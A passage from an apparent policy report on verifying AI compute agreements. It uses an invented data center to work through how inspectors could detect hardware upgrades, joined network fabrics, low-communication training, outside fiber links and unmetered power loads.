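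For the H100, the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It uses 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The November 2026 US export rule offers a check on that number. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. That makes 16,000 TPP per chip, or 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. (VOA's figure of 330 chips for the same threshold makes sense if it refers to a newer model.)

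NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* lists 360 × 10^15 dense operations per second at 8 bits for a rack of 72 accelerators. At 16 bits, the rack runs at half that speed, or 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second per accelerator. For a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA lists dense speeds of 288 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and 1,260 × 10^15 at 8 bits. If a Rubin rack draws 227 kW, 10 MW can power 44 of them.

| | H100 servers | GB200 racks at 140 kW | Vera Rubin racks at 227 kW |
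|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 250 | 70 | 44 |
| Accelerators | 8,000 | 5,040 | 3,168 |
| Operations per second, 16-bit | 7.9 × 10^18 | 12.6 × 10^18 | 12.7 × 10^18 |
| Operations per second, 8-bit | 15.8 × 10^18 | 25.2 × 10^18 | 55.4 × 10^18 |
| Accelerator memory | 640 TB | 938 TB | 911 TB |
| Weight of the racks | About 175 tonnes | 95 tonnes | 80 tonnes |

With GB200 racks, the building gets 1.6 times the speed from 37 percent fewer accelerators. This estimate is cautious because the assumed 140 kW per rack is more than a GB200 rack needs. At NVIDIA's figure of 120 kW, the operator could fit 83 racks into the 10 MW and get 1.9 times the speed. Ardestani and colleagues' planning figures for Meta's cluster gave the same ratio.

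The result for Vera Rubin depends heavily on precision. At 16 bits, the 44 Vera Rubin racks are barely faster than 70 GB200 racks, but at 8 bits they are more than twice as fast as the GB200 racks and 3.5 times as fast as the old H100s. An agreement that counts only 16-bit speed, as the treaty draft's H100-equivalent does, would miss most of the gain for an operator who trains at 8 bits. The building as it stands today is below the 10^19 ceiling proposed by Miotti and colleagues if its speed is measured at 16 bits, but above it if measured at 8 bits.

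These are peak speeds, and a training run may do only part of its arithmetic at 8 bits. Still, at the 40 percent of peak assumed earlier, the 10^27-operation run would take about ten years in the old building at 16 bits and under a year and a half on the Rubin racks at 8 bits. NVIDIA similarly projects that Vera Rubin can train a very large model in a month with a quarter as many accelerators as GB200.

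Memory and networking also improve. A trillion-parameter model that needs 200 H100s across 25 servers fits in two GB200 racks, or in one Vera Rubin rack, which has 20.7 terabytes of memory.

The electricity and cooling totals stay flat throughout because they depend on the energy the chips use, not on how much arithmetic they do with it. At 16-bit precision, the H100 servers perform about 0.8 trillion operations per joule and the GB200 racks about 1.3 trillion.

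The change is obvious inside the hall. Seventy racks, each about twice as heavy as the old ones, have replaced the original 250, and the other 180 positions are empty or hold something new. The hall now has liquid cooling, and none of the accelerators' serial numbers appear in the baseline record. About 130 tonnes of old servers have also left the building. The inspector should ask where they went, because their 8,000 H100s would be just as useful for training in another building.

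### New boards in existing racks

A replacement is much harder to notice if the hall already has liquid-cooled racks. Suppose the baseline record lists 70 GB200 racks, and the operator later puts newer boards in them. The number of racks, their positions and the coolant pipes could stay the same.

The work could also be quick. Swapping a compute tray in a Vera Rubin rack takes about five minutes, according to Hashrate Index. The 70 racks hold 1,260 trays, so four teams working at that speed would finish in a little over three working days, not counting tests and repairs. An annual visit could easily miss the swap.

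How much the operator has to change around the boards depends on how different the two generations are. An old rack may not accept new trays even if the designs are shared, though NVIDIA says that the Vera Rubin rack offers a "seamless transition" from earlier designs. A Vera Rubin rack at 227 kW would need about 4,500 amps at 50 volts, far more than the roughly 2,800 that a busbar like Lenovo's can carry. The switch trays would also have to change, because Vera Rubin uses a newer version of the scale-up network. If the operator refilled all 70 racks and ran them at full power, the racks would draw about 16 MW, and the meters would show a 6 MW increase. To stay at 10 MW, the operator would have to leave 26 racks empty or limit the chips' power.

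A swap between closely related generations may involve none of this. A GB300 rack is rated only 15 kW higher than a GB200 rack, so the busbar and feeds might stay. The inspector would then have to rely on delivery records, the discarded boards, and the trays' model and serial numbers. At 29 kg each, 1,260 old trays weigh about 37 tonnes.

Some loose boards are spares for repairs. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site equal to 2 percent of the order, so that technicians can make repairs by the next business day. For 70 racks, that means about 25 compute trays, with 100 accelerators in total. A stock of 200 trays would need another explanation. The baseline record should list the spares, and the inspector should count them again on each visit.

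### Counting the accelerators

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras. A full count is possible but slow. If the operator's staff needed ten minutes to open each of the 1,000 H100 servers, show its accelerators and close it, the count would take one team 167 hours, or about four weeks. Many servers would also have to stop running during the inspection.

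A quicker way is for the operator to supply an electronic list of every accelerator and its serial number, which management software can produce in minutes. The inspector then opens a random sample of racks and compares their contents with the list. This can work only if the inspector chooses the racks during the visit, so that nobody knows in advance which ones to prepare.

The number of racks an inspector needs to open depends on how many hold something other than what the operator declared. If D of the building's N racks do, the chance that the first rack opened matches the declaration is (N − D) ÷ N. If it matches, the chance that the second does too is (N − D − 1) ÷ (N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of missing every mismatched rack, and the inspector needs to open enough racks to bring that chance down to 5 percent.

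| Share of racks with undeclared contents | Racks to open out of 250 | Racks to open out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 5 |
| One in five | 14 | 13 |
| One in ten | 27 | 24 |
| About one in 25 (10 of 250, or 3 of 70) | 64 | 44 |
| A single rack | 238 | 67 |

When a large share of the racks has new hardware, the number that must be opened to find it hardly depends on the size of the hall. In a full replacement like Case 3, opening any one rack is enough. But a single rack may well matter under the agreement, because one GB200 rack has the 16-bit speed of about 180 H100s, and in that case sampling saves almost no work.

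The table assumes that the inspector checks everything in each chosen rack and always recognizes a wrong board. If the operator replaced one server in each of 25 racks, an inspector who sampled 27 racks but opened only one of the four servers in each would probably miss the change. The sample should also cover racks declared as storage or ordinary servers, since accelerators could be there too. Feeds and hoses can help the inspector identify suspicious racks. If a rack listed as 10 kW storage has a 140 kW feed, the inspector should open it even if the random draw didn't select it.

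Serial numbers let the inspector tell an old accelerator from a new one of the same model. Some numbers will change because failed accelerators are replaced. If 5 percent of the 8,000 accelerators failed in a year (an assumed figure), the inspector would find 400 new numbers, scattered across the hall and matching entries in the repair log. Finding 400 new numbers in adjacent racks, or a new model number anywhere, would be more suspicious. Labels are easy to change, so the inspector should also ask the staff to switch on a sample of machines, and compare the serial number read electronically from each chip with the one on its label.

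Seals can protect places that nobody needs to enter between visits, such as an empty hall or a storeroom of retired servers. They are impractical on the doors of working racks, because technicians would have to break them for every repair.

Cameras are more useful at the entrances. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, their main purpose is to make sure declared chips don't leave, but the same recordings would show new racks arriving. Footage from the loading dock would almost certainly show a delivery of 50 racks. It might not distinguish a cart of new compute trays from one of repaired trays, so the agreement would have to require operators to log deliveries of boards as well as racks.

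### What checks at customers' sites have found

Governments and chip makers already inspect accelerators at customers' sites to enforce US export controls. These inspectors are looking for missing accelerators rather than added ones, but they also have to establish how many accelerators there are, what type they are and where they are.

One of the longest-running cases concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Nvidia also made several spot checks of Megaspeed's sites in Southeast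 Asia during 2025.

Nvidia said in November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the accelerators were where they were supposed to be. But Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of the newer Blackwell accelerators in the data centers. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the number in storage matched the number still unaccounted for. Without that comparison, outsiders can conclude only that Nvidia saw some of the accelerators on the days it visited.

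An inspector can compare a data center's power capacity with its hardware shipments without visiting the site. Suspicion of Megaspeed grew partly from such a comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* cites a Bloomberg report on the gap between the data-center capacity the company declared and the hardware it imported. In the invented building, 20 MW could run at most 142 racks at 140 kW each, or about 10,000 accelerators. If shipping records showed 30,000 going to that address, most of them would have to be in storage or at another site.

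A data-center company can also reassign capacity to a different tenant between visits. Free Malaysia Today reports that one company told its lenders in February 2026 that it had reassigned all 68.4 MW earmarked for Megaspeed to another cloud company. The baseline record should therefore list the tenants, since a new tenant may bring its own accelerators.

Companies can overstate what an inspection shows. In December 2025, Megaspeed said that on-site inspections by the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The ministry disputed this interpretation of its visits in a November 2026 statement, saying that routine visits "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared", as quoted in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing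 Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

By then, Megaspeed had hired a law firm to inventory all its accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that the company hadn't disclosed how many it owned or what the US inspectors had examined. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The United States blacklisted it later that month. An inspectorate for an AI agreement could avoid some of this confusion by publishing what each visit covered, even if it kept the counts confidential.

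The machines that inspectors count may be fake. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent servers to China and displayed thousands of non-working replicas in their place. According to the indictment, the replicas stood in a rented warehouse during the server manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and the defendants later set some up again for a Commerce Department inspection. The defendants are presumed innocent.

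If the allegations are true, a count based on appearance and labels could have failed completely. Powering on a random sample would be a much better test, and it is easier in a working data hall than in a warehouse because power and cooling are already there. Surveillance cameras reportedly recorded people preparing the replicas, which is a reason to keep recordings from before an inspection as well as during it.

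Serial numbers proved more useful in November 2026, after Bloomberg reported that a 72-accelerator system made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte was in a Shanghai data center. Bloomberg had identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte used the serial numbers to trace the system to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but said it didn't know how the system had reached Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier argued that such racks were too large and heavy to smuggle easily, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*. Weight makes a rack easier to notice on arrival, but this one apparently crossed at least one border without being stopped.

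In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers on-site inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, and would keep them for high-risk exports. Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor cost less but are easier to stage or fake. A third method estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to exchange signals with trusted servers nearby. Avellar suggests using this method first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. In the invented building, it could reveal an added accelerator that its owner had registered at another site. It would not find an accelerator that was unregistered or still in its box, so an inspector would have to look for those in person.

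## Checking the optical cabling between accelerators

The inspector has to follow the network's cables and count its switches to determine how many accelerators can train one model together, because even an exact count of the accelerators doesn't show this. In Case 4, the number that can train together rises from 2,000 to 8,000 through network changes alone, while every accelerator, serial number and power feed matches the baseline record.

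### Why one model needs so many cables

Accelerators that train a model together must exchange results after each step before any can start the next, so one slow transfer delays the whole run. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks that OpenAI and Microsoft use for such runs, which can need 100,000 accelerators or more.

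The data that accelerators exchange depends on how the developer divides the work. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) lists four methods. Tensor parallelism splits single calculations among accelerators, which must exchange data so quickly that they normally stay within one scale-up network. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of accelerators a few of the model's layers, and the groups pass intermediate results along. In data parallelism, each group has its own copy of the model, and the groups average their updates. Expert parallelism suits models with many specialized parts, which are spread across accelerators, and the network sends each piece of text to the accelerators that hold the relevant parts.

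Pipeline, data and expert parallelism can extend across racks, where the scale-out fabric carries their traffic. An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes per second to other GPUs in the same server but only 50 through a 400-gigabit network port. The fabric is useful despite its lower speed because it connects thousands of accelerators.

### Telling the fabric from other networks

The back of a server is a good place to start. An ordinary server needs only one or two network cables, while each H100 server in the invented building has eight ports for the scale-out fabric, one per accelerator. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind a Chinese language model, describes servers with eight such ports and a ninth for a separate storage network. In a 72-accelerator rack described by the network-equipment maker Cisco, each compute tray has four adapters for traffic between racks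 and one for traffic with the rest of the data center.

A fiber cord runs from each port to an overhead tray or a patch panel, a board of sockets where technicians join short cords to permanent trunk cables. The trunks contain dozens or hundreds of fibers and lead to racks that hold only switches. Transceivers and cords cover almost the whole front of each switch.

The number of fast cables is the clearest difference from an ordinary network. NVIDIA's *Major Components*, a parts list for 127 servers with 1,016 accelerators, includes 2,040 400-gigabit-per-second cables for the fabric and 1,536 transceivers for its switches. It also includes a little over 300 1-gigabit-per-second copper cables, of the kind found in any data center, to connect management ports on servers, switches and power strips.

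The brand or type of switch is less useful evidence. InfiniBand, a network technology from scientific supercomputers, was once a fair sign of a training cluster, but Ethernet made up about two-thirds of switch sales for AI clusters in the first quarter of 2026, according to market research cited in TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Face a Networking Bottleneck as GPU Clusters Grow*. The inspector should therefore check port speeds and where the cables go. Operators often make this easier by keeping the networks separate. The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has one physical network for training traffic and another for data, saved progress and management, so that storage doesn't slow training.

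The scale-up network is usually easy to recognize because it consists of copper inside a server or rack. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) puts the practical limit of electrical scale-up links at one rack, or about 72 to 144 accelerators. However, *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) reports that current specifications allow up to 1,024 accelerators in one scale-up network with a single level of switches, and that larger two-level designs commonly span several racks and use optical links. Some of the fiber between racks may therefore belong to the scale-up network, and the inspector needs the maker's drawings to tell which.

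### Counting switches and links

Most large fabrics are some form of fat tree, a network with enough links at every level for all the accelerators to send at full speed at once. The number of ports on each switch determines the network's size.

In a network with two levels, or tiers, of 64-port switches, each leaf switch on the lower level uses 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for links to the spine switches above. Each spine switch can connect to 64 leaves, so the largest such network has 64 leaves and 2,048 accelerators. The leaves' 2,048 upward links fill 32 spine switches, for a total of 96 switches.

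With a third tier of core switches above the spines, the network can be much larger. The limits are:

Two tiers: accelerators = ports² ÷ 2

Three tiers: accelerators = ports³ ÷ 4

With 64-port switches, a three-tier network can connect up to 65,536 accelerators. Each tier has one link per accelerator, because a full-bandwidth network needs the same capacity at every tier. NVIDIA's parts list fits this rule, with 1,016 links from accelerators to leaf switches and 1,024 from leaf switches to spine switches, for a total of 2,040.

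In Case 1, the same rule gives at least 7,200 new links, because each of the 3,600 accelerators needs one link to the leaves and another to the spines. Cisco also gives 72 ports per rack for a single network, and 144 if the operator builds two in parallel. New racks with empty fabric ports would be odd, because each rack could then train only models that fit within its own 72 accelerators.

### Joining the four clusters

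Each group of 2,000 accelerators in the invented building almost fills a two-tier network of 64-port switches. The four groups have 96 switches each, or 384 in total. To join the groups at full bandwidth with the same kind of switch, the operator has to add a third tier.

Each spine now uses all 64 of its ports for leaves. In a three-tier network it can use only 32, because the other 32 have to connect to the core. The operator therefore needs 256 spines instead of 128, and their 8,192 upward links fill 128 core switches. With the 256 existing leaves, the joined network has 640 switches. That is 256 more switches and 8,192 more links than before. About 4,000 of the old cables between leaves and spines also have to move to the new spines.

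NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* confirms the count. Its design for 2,048 accelerators has 64 leaves and 32 spines, and its design for 8,192 has 256 leaves, 256 spines and 128 core switches, with 8,192 cables in each tier. (The same table lists core cables for the smaller design, which has no core switches. This looks like a misprint.)

An inspector could hardly miss an addition of this size. At 16 switches to a rack, the new switches would fill 16 racks. NVIDIA's parts list implies 32 transceivers per 64-port switch, each serving two ports, so the new switches would need 8,192 transceivers. If the new cables were each 3 mm thick and all ran through one tray 60 cm wide, with half the space left as gaps, they would lie 19 cm deep. The addition would be much less noticeable on the power meters, since at an assumed 1.5 kW per switch, peak power would rise by 0.4 MW, or about 3 percent.

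Installation would also be quick. Ten people could install all 8,192 cables in about nine working days if each cable took one technician five minutes to lay, plug in and test.

### Why the third tier may be missing

A full third tier is the most conspicuous way to join the groups. Operators often build tapered networks instead, with fewer links at the top than at the bottom, because switches and transceivers are expensive. In this building, a third tier with one-eighth of the full bandwidth would add about 32 switches and 1,024 links.

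Even this may be more than a training run needs. For a trillion-parameter model, the exchange between groups was estimated earlier at 2 terabytes per group per step, which would take 1.25 seconds if each group had 32 links of 400 gigabits per second. DeepSeek's 2,048 accelerators took about 20 seconds per step when training DeepSeek-V3, so the exchange would take only a few percent of the time. For this kind of data-parallel run, 128 cables and two core switches could perform almost as well as the full third tier. Expert parallelism across all four groups would need far more.

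Operators can also avoid a third tier by dividing the network into planes, separate networks that run side by side. In DeepSeek's design, each of a server's eight accelerators connects to its own plane, and data for another plane first crosses the server's scale-up network. The design can connect up to 16,384 accelerators with two tiers of 64-port switches. With 2,048 accelerators, training ran at practically the same speed as on a conventional network, processing 272.8 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day compared with 272.5 billion on the conventional one.

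Eight planes for 8,192 accelerators need 48 switches each, or 384 in total, which is as many as the building already has. The operator could carry out Case 4 without adding a switch, and an inspector who counted switches and links would find no change. But about seven in eight of the cables between leaves and spines would end at a different switch than before. An inspector who traced any two of the cables between leaves and spines at random and compared them with the cable schedule would have a 98 percent chance of noticing the change.

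OpenAI and Microsoft apply the same idea to each accelerator's own port, splitting an 800-gigabit port into four or eight slower ones, each on its own plane. A switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits then has 512 at 100 gigabits, and two tiers of switches can join 131,072 accelerators. Araujo and colleagues calculate that this design needs two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-tier network. OpenAI has already used it to run training jobs with 50,000 and 75,000 accelerators. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes a related design with shuffle boxes, which rearrange fibers between planes to reduce the cabling. The boxes draw no power, so an inspector won't find them by following electrical feeds.

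Newer switches reduce the count further. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) describes a switch that can have 256 ports of 400 gigabits per second each. By the formula above, two tiers of these can connect 32,768 accelerators, and the building would need only 96 switches.

| How the operator joins the groups | Switches afterwards | Cables |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups, as in the baseline | 384 | About 16,000 |
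| Full third tier | 640 | 8,192 more, and about 4,000 moved |
| Third tier with one-eighth of the bandwidth | About 416 | 1,024 more |
| Eight planes with the existing switches | 384 | None added, about 7,000 moved |
| Two tiers of 256-port switches | 96 | About the same number, all on new switches |

The number of switches can thus rise, stay the same or fall by three-quarters, but all these designs add at least some fast links between groups that had none. If 128 of the building's 16,500 or so cables joined the groups, an inspector who traced 60 at random would find at least one of them only about 37 percent of the time. The inspector therefore also has to account for every fiber that crosses from one group to another.

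Some of the fiber linking groups of accelerators may have been installed when the hall was built. Pulling trunk cables through a working hall is disruptive, so builders often install more than the first tenant needs. The operator can later connect the groups by adding switches and short cords at the patch panels, which leaves the cable trays looking the same. The baseline record should list each unused trunk and the location of both ends, and the inspector should check whether the dust caps on those ends are still in place.

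Optical circuit switches are harder to deal with. They redirect light from one fiber to another, often with tiny mirrors, without converting it to an electrical signal. *ACOS* (2026) proposes building networks from arrays of cheap optical switches. In its smallest design, 16 accelerators can work as one network or as two networks of eight, and the switches cost about $125 per accelerator. If the four groups were connected through such switches, the operator could use software to join or separate the groups, and the cables would match the schedule either way. An inspector who finds such a switch should treat all the groups it connects as a single cluster, whatever its setting during the inspection.

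Co-packaged optics convert signals to light inside the switch package, so there are no plug-in transceivers to count on site or look for in delivery records. The fibers remain, and the inspector can count their connectors instead.

The operator's own software can help with these checks. In the networks of Araujo and colleagues, programs on every server together test every link in the fabric each millisecond to find faults. An inspector could ask for the resulting map and check parts of it by hand. Scattered differences from the baseline are normal because links fail. *An Information-Geometric Framework* attributes 35 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, a Meta model, to switches and cables. But repairs usually leave a cable's two ends where they were, so they don't explain new links between groups.

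### Whether other uses need the same network

Running a finished model requires far less communication between groups of accelerators than training one. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. During training, copies of the model have to exchange 1.3 terabytes of updates at every step, or more than 100 gigabytes per second if a step takes ten seconds. A group of 72 accelerators serving the model to users takes in and sends out only text, at about 1.4 megabytes per second. In a small experiment with two servers and four accelerators, training produced roughly 100,000 times as much traffic between the servers as inference did.

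That experiment used models small enough to fit on one or two accelerators. Large models are spread over many accelerators, and inference also needs a fast network within such a group. DeepSeek serves its models using expert parallelism, with transfers that ideally take about 120 microseconds, so a few extra microseconds of delay matter. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes inference as more sensitive to network delay than training. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* proposes optical scale-up networks of more than 1,152 accelerators specifically for inference.

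The extent of the dense network better distinguishes training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that groups of about 128 chips are large enough for efficient inference, while developers typically train across thousands. It proposes limiting the bandwidth between such groups so that a large training run would take perhaps 100 times as long. In the invented building, 8,000 accelerators would make about 62 groups of 128. Serving users would require dense cabling within each group but very little between groups, so an operator would gain little for inference by joining four clusters of 2,000.

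The operator could still have an innocent reason for the cabling. Araujo and colleagues want full bandwidth throughout the cluster partly because jobs are easier to place when they can run on whichever accelerators are free. A cloud company could give the same reason for a network of almost any size. The inspector can't refute this from the cables, but under an agreement that limits training capacity, the operator's reason doesn't matter much, because the building can train on all 8,000 accelerators either way.

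Reinforcement learning is harder to detect from cabling. The model attempts many tasks and learns from those it does well. Most of the accelerators generate attempts, which is inference, and a smaller number update the model. The network mainly has to send out new versions of the model. If the trainers sent a new 671-billion-parameter version every ten minutes, each group of accelerators generating attempts would receive 1.3 terabytes, or about 18 gigabits per second on average, which a single 400-gigabit cable could carry easily. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that bandwidth limits may not work against reinforcement learning, or against methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters. An inspector who finds sparse cabling can't rule out either.

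Scientific computing is the closest match to training. A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into blocks, and neighboring blocks exchange results at every step, so supercomputers use the same kinds of fat tree and often the same InfiniBand switches. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test scientific computing programs. The inspector has to look at the chips and software to tell a supercomputer from a training cluster.

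Cryptocurrency mining needs almost no network, because each machine works alone and only receives a small task and returns an answer. A mining hall may use as much power as the hypothetical building, but an inspector would expect to find cheap copper Ethernet there. A fiber in a 400-gigabit port would therefore contradict a claim that the building is used for mining.

Inspecting the cables can establish how much traffic a network could carry, but the actual traffic has to be measured. A 400-gigabit port can move 50 gigabytes per second, 50,000 times the limit of 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose to separate inference from training. Their monitor is software on the operator's own machines, and they acknowledge that the operator could trivially falsify its readings. Baker and colleagues instead suggest network taps, which are separate devices that both sides have vetted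 and that are attached to the cables. A tap misses anything that travels over another cable, so Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that guards, access controls and inspections ensure that the taps are correctly wired. An accurate cable schedule would therefore be useful even to inspectors who rely mostly on taps.

### Training with little communication

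The arithmetic so far assumes that the groups exchange updates after every step. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each group instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates. The groups then combine the changes to their copies and continue from the result.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes one of the most advanced versions. The method divides the model into 24 pieces, and the groups exchange one piece at each step, which keeps traffic low and even. No group has to wait for a slower one. With eight groups, the method performed about as well as conventional training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The largest model averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for conventional training.

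Decoupled DiLoCo needs much less bandwidth between sites than conventional training. The Google team simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across two sites, with one-second steps. To keep the accelerators computing 90 percent of the time, conventional training needed 104 gigabits per second between the sites and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 1.7. Compressing the updates to 4 bits per number reduced this to 0.43. In a real run, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups spread across the United States, at about the same speed as in a single data center. Conventional training over the same links was more than ten times slower, although the team calls the comparison somewhat contrived because it had reserved no extra bandwidth.

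*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections is broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), methods that kept the accelerators busier over links of only 100 and 200 megabits per second produced somewhat worse models.

These results allow a rough estimate for the invented building. DiLoCo needs more bandwidth for larger models and less when steps take longer. A trillion-parameter model is 200 times larger than the one Google simulated, and its steps might take 20 seconds instead of one. Two groups would then need about 17 gigabits per second and four groups about 26, which is close to the 25-gigabit limit in the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It. With 4-bit updates, four groups would need 6 or 7 gigabits per second. One 400-gigabit cable per group would be more than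 enough, so if DiLoCo works at this scale, Case 4 needs almost no new cabling.

Nobody has shown publicly that low-communication training works for a trillion-parameter model, which would be 14 times the size of Covenant-72B. The largest decentralized runs still use a tiny share of the computing behind a frontier model. Each group of accelerators also still needs a dense fabric inside it. Google's team describes each group as a smaller version of a conventional training job, and its tests went up to 16 groups. In the invented building, 16 groups would have 500 accelerators each, far more than one rack or server can connect. Low-communication training therefore makes the size of the fabric a weaker guide to the size of the run, but an inspector who found no scale-out fabric at all could still be fairly confident that the building wasn't training a very large model from scratch.

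Anyone who can measure the traffic can also detect low-communication training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their two servers, which exchanged data only every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic between the servers from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, compared with an average of about 10 kilobytes for inference.

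### Fiber that leaves the building

If groups of accelerators inside a building can train together over a few cables, groups in different buildings can too. The inspector should therefore record every place where fiber enters the building, usually one or two small rooms where underground ducts come through the wall. New ducts, fresh trench repairs or a new splice box, where technicians join two lengths of cable, show that someone has added fiber since the last visit.

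The amount of fiber is a poor guide to its capacity, because equipment at each end can send many colors of light through the same pair of fibers, each carrying its own signal. A pair with 64 colors at 400 gigabits per second each carries 25.6 terabits per second, enough to exchange the 2 terabytes of a conventional training step in 0.6 seconds. An operator could greatly increase the capacity of an old cable by changing the equipment in the entry room. The inspector should look there for new multiplexers, which combine the colors, and for transceivers designed to reach tens of kilometers.

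Distance limits some kinds of training more than others. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 km through fiber, while Araujo and colleagues measured a delay of 6.5 microseconds between accelerators that communicate through the upper switches of one cluster. The added delay would severely slow tensor parallelism, which exchanges data many times within a step, but it hardly affects groups of accelerators that exchange updates once every several seconds.

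Data centers have many ordinary reasons for fast outside connections. They copy data to backup sites, receive large datasets from customers and share work with neighboring buildings of the same cloud company. Inference is a weaker explanation because text takes little bandwidth. At 1.4 megabytes per second for every 72 accelerators, all 8,000 in the invented building would send and receive about 1.2 gigabits of text per second. Images and video need more. Loading a new model can briefly fill a fast link, but only in one direction, whereas training exchanges data in both directions for weeks.

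Inspectors learn the most from finding out where the fiber goes. A line to a public internet exchange, where many networks meet, is routine, but a private line to another building full of accelerators needs an explanation even if it carries little traffic. The operator's lease or construction contract for the line should name the location at the other end. If that is another AI data center, the inspectors should visit it and count its accelerators together with these 8,000.

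## Measuring power and heat while the equipment runs

An inspector could do most of the checks so far with every computer switched off. Instruments can measure how much power the running equipment draws, how much heat it gives off, and how both change over time. They can detect a load that the inspector hasn't found by walking through the building, and some can keep recording after the inspector leaves.

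### Comparing electricity with heat

Nearly all the electricity that computing equipment uses leaves as heat, so meters on the power feeds and heat meters on the cooling pipes should show nearly the same number of megawatts. A power meter records only what passes through it, so it would miss electricity from any cable or backup generator that bypasses it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking power readings against the building's cooling equipment and heat.

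If the 50 racks of Case 1 are running at full power, the two readings also help the inspector work out how the racks get their electricity.

| Electricity meters | Heat meters | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 12 MW | 12 MW | No added load is running |
| 19 MW | 19 MW | The added load uses feeds that have meters |
| 12 MW | 19 MW | A supply has no meter, or a power meter reads low |
| 19 MW | 12 MW | Heat leaves by a path that has no meter, or a flow meter reads low |

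When the added load is on a metered feed, the power and heat readings rise together and still agree, so the inspector has to notice that 19 MW is more than the baseline record allows.

The power and heat meters must cover the same equipment. If the heat meters are on the chilled-water pipes that serve the halls, the power meters have to include the lights and the fans of the room air units, because these also warm the water. Both readings should be averages over several hours, because water, racks and concrete floors store heat. Some sites keep a tank of chilled water in case a chiller fails. A tank of 1,000 cubic meters that warms by 10°C could absorb the building's 12 MW for almost an hour, so the heat meters should be between the halls and the tank.

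How small a load the comparison can reveal depends on the accuracy of the meters. The accuracies here are assumptions, and the example leaves out fans and lights. Suppose the typical error (one standard deviation) is 1 percent for the electricity meters, 3 percent for the flow meter and 0.1°C for each of two thermometers. If the water warms by 10°C, the two thermometers together add an error of 1.4 percent. Suppose also that the heat escaping through walls and ventilation is uncertain by 0.1 MW. At 12 MW, the four errors are 0.12, 0.36, 0.17 and 0.1 MW. If they are independent, they combine to:

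√(0.12² + 0.36² + 0.17² + 0.10²) = 0.43 MW

An inspector who accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of comparisons with no unmetered load should ask questions when heat exceeds metered electricity by more than 0.7 MW. An unmetered load has to be about 1.4 MW, or ten racks with 720 accelerators in total, to exceed that threshold 95 percent of the time. Case 1 is five times that size, but a few added racks would probably go undetected.

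With more accurate instruments (0.2 percent for electricity, 0.5 percent for flow and 0.4 percent for the temperature difference), the smallest load the inspector could reliably find falls to about 0.4 MW, or three racks. Most of the remaining error comes from heat escaping through the building, so even better meters would help little. In a building that cools its halls directly with outside air, the inspector would have to measure the air flow through large openings. If that measurement were uncertain by 10 percent, the limit would be about 4 MW, or 28 racks.

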